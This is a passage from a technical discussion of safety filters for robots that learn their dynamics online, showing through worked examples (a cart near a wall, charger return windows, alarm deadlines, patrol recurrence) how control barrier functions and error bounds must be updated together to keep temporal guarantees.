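Some gaps look easier to close than others. For one deadline and a robot that sets its own velocity, a designer could build a filter from published parts by combining the travel-time barrier from the last section with an initial error bound small enough for the deadline, then narrowing the bound by keeping the overlap of the old and new intervals. For a robot with momentum, the designer also needs a worst-case travel time for every position and velocity, and has to recompute it as the model changes.

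Ordered visits add the problem of keeping several barriers consistent. In the earlier cart example, the cart must visit A before B, and there is a wall at p = 20. If the brakes are certain to deliver at least a m/s², the barrier function both before and after the visit to A is

b = 20 − p − v²/(2a).

Suppose the data raise a from 1 to 1.25, but the filter updates only the function for "A unvisited". That function now accepts p = 5 at 6 m/s, since the cart needs 14.4 metres to stop and has 15. The cart brakes fully and enters A at p = 6 with a speed of about 5.8 m/s. There the filter switches to the function for "A visited", which still uses the old value of a and therefore requires 16.8 metres when only 14 remain. The quadratic program has no solution, even though the cart can stop in time. The filter therefore has to update both functions together, or the later one first.

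The charging rule lets the robot learn gradually, but nested windows require the filter to certify trips the robot has not yet made. Suppose a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s has to return within 90 seconds of leaving its charger. The error bound is 0.5 m/s on unexplored ground and 0.1 m/s on explored ground, and the filter updates its model only while the robot is charging. If the outward trip takes one second per metre, the robot may go 30 metres on the first trip, because the return could take 60 seconds. On the second trip it already knows those 30 metres and may go 39 metres, and on the third it may go 41.5. The distance approaches a limit of 42.6 metres. Before the first trip, the filter may therefore be unable to certify a second task that has a deadline at a place 41 metres away, even though it could certify that task later.

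When the formula allows alternatives, the filter should keep a barrier for each. If a robot is on its way to a certified charger and new data suggest that another is closer, the filter should let it change course only if the other charger's barrier is also non-negative at that moment. Choosing the charger with the higher barrier value, as Yüksel and colleagues do, satisfies this condition if every bound is correct and updates only narrow them.

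When an outside event starts a deadline, the robot may have no time to adjust to a new error bound. In the earlier alarm example, the robot has ten time steps to come within one unit of a point, and its top speed is one unit per step. It must always stay within 10 units of the point if the error is up to 0.1 units per step, and within 9 if the error is up to 0.2. If the robot is 9.5 units away when an update raises the bound from 0.1 to 0.2, and the alarm sounds at that moment, it may arrive late. Keeping the overlap of the error intervals again prevents this. But the filter may also have to learn how other vehicles or people move, and those can change their behaviour at any time. In Li and Belta's simulation, the barriers did not cover the moving obstacles.

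Recurrence is the hardest case because the model updates never end. Suppose a ranking function measures the worst-case travel time to a patrol station. If the robot reduces this time by four seconds between updates and each update adds five, the robot may never arrive, even though the function falls whenever the model stays the same. To guarantee the next visit, the designer has to limit the total time that updates can add before it.

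Such increases can happen even when the data are good. Castañeda and colleagues use the error bound βσ(x), where β grows with the number of data points N. Where the robot collects no new data, σ(x) stays the same, so the bound widens as data arrive from elsewhere. With δ = 0.05, κ = 1 and a small η, going from 100 to 1,000 data points widens it by almost 50%. Using the intersection of all error intervals so far prevents this widening if the dynamics do not change.
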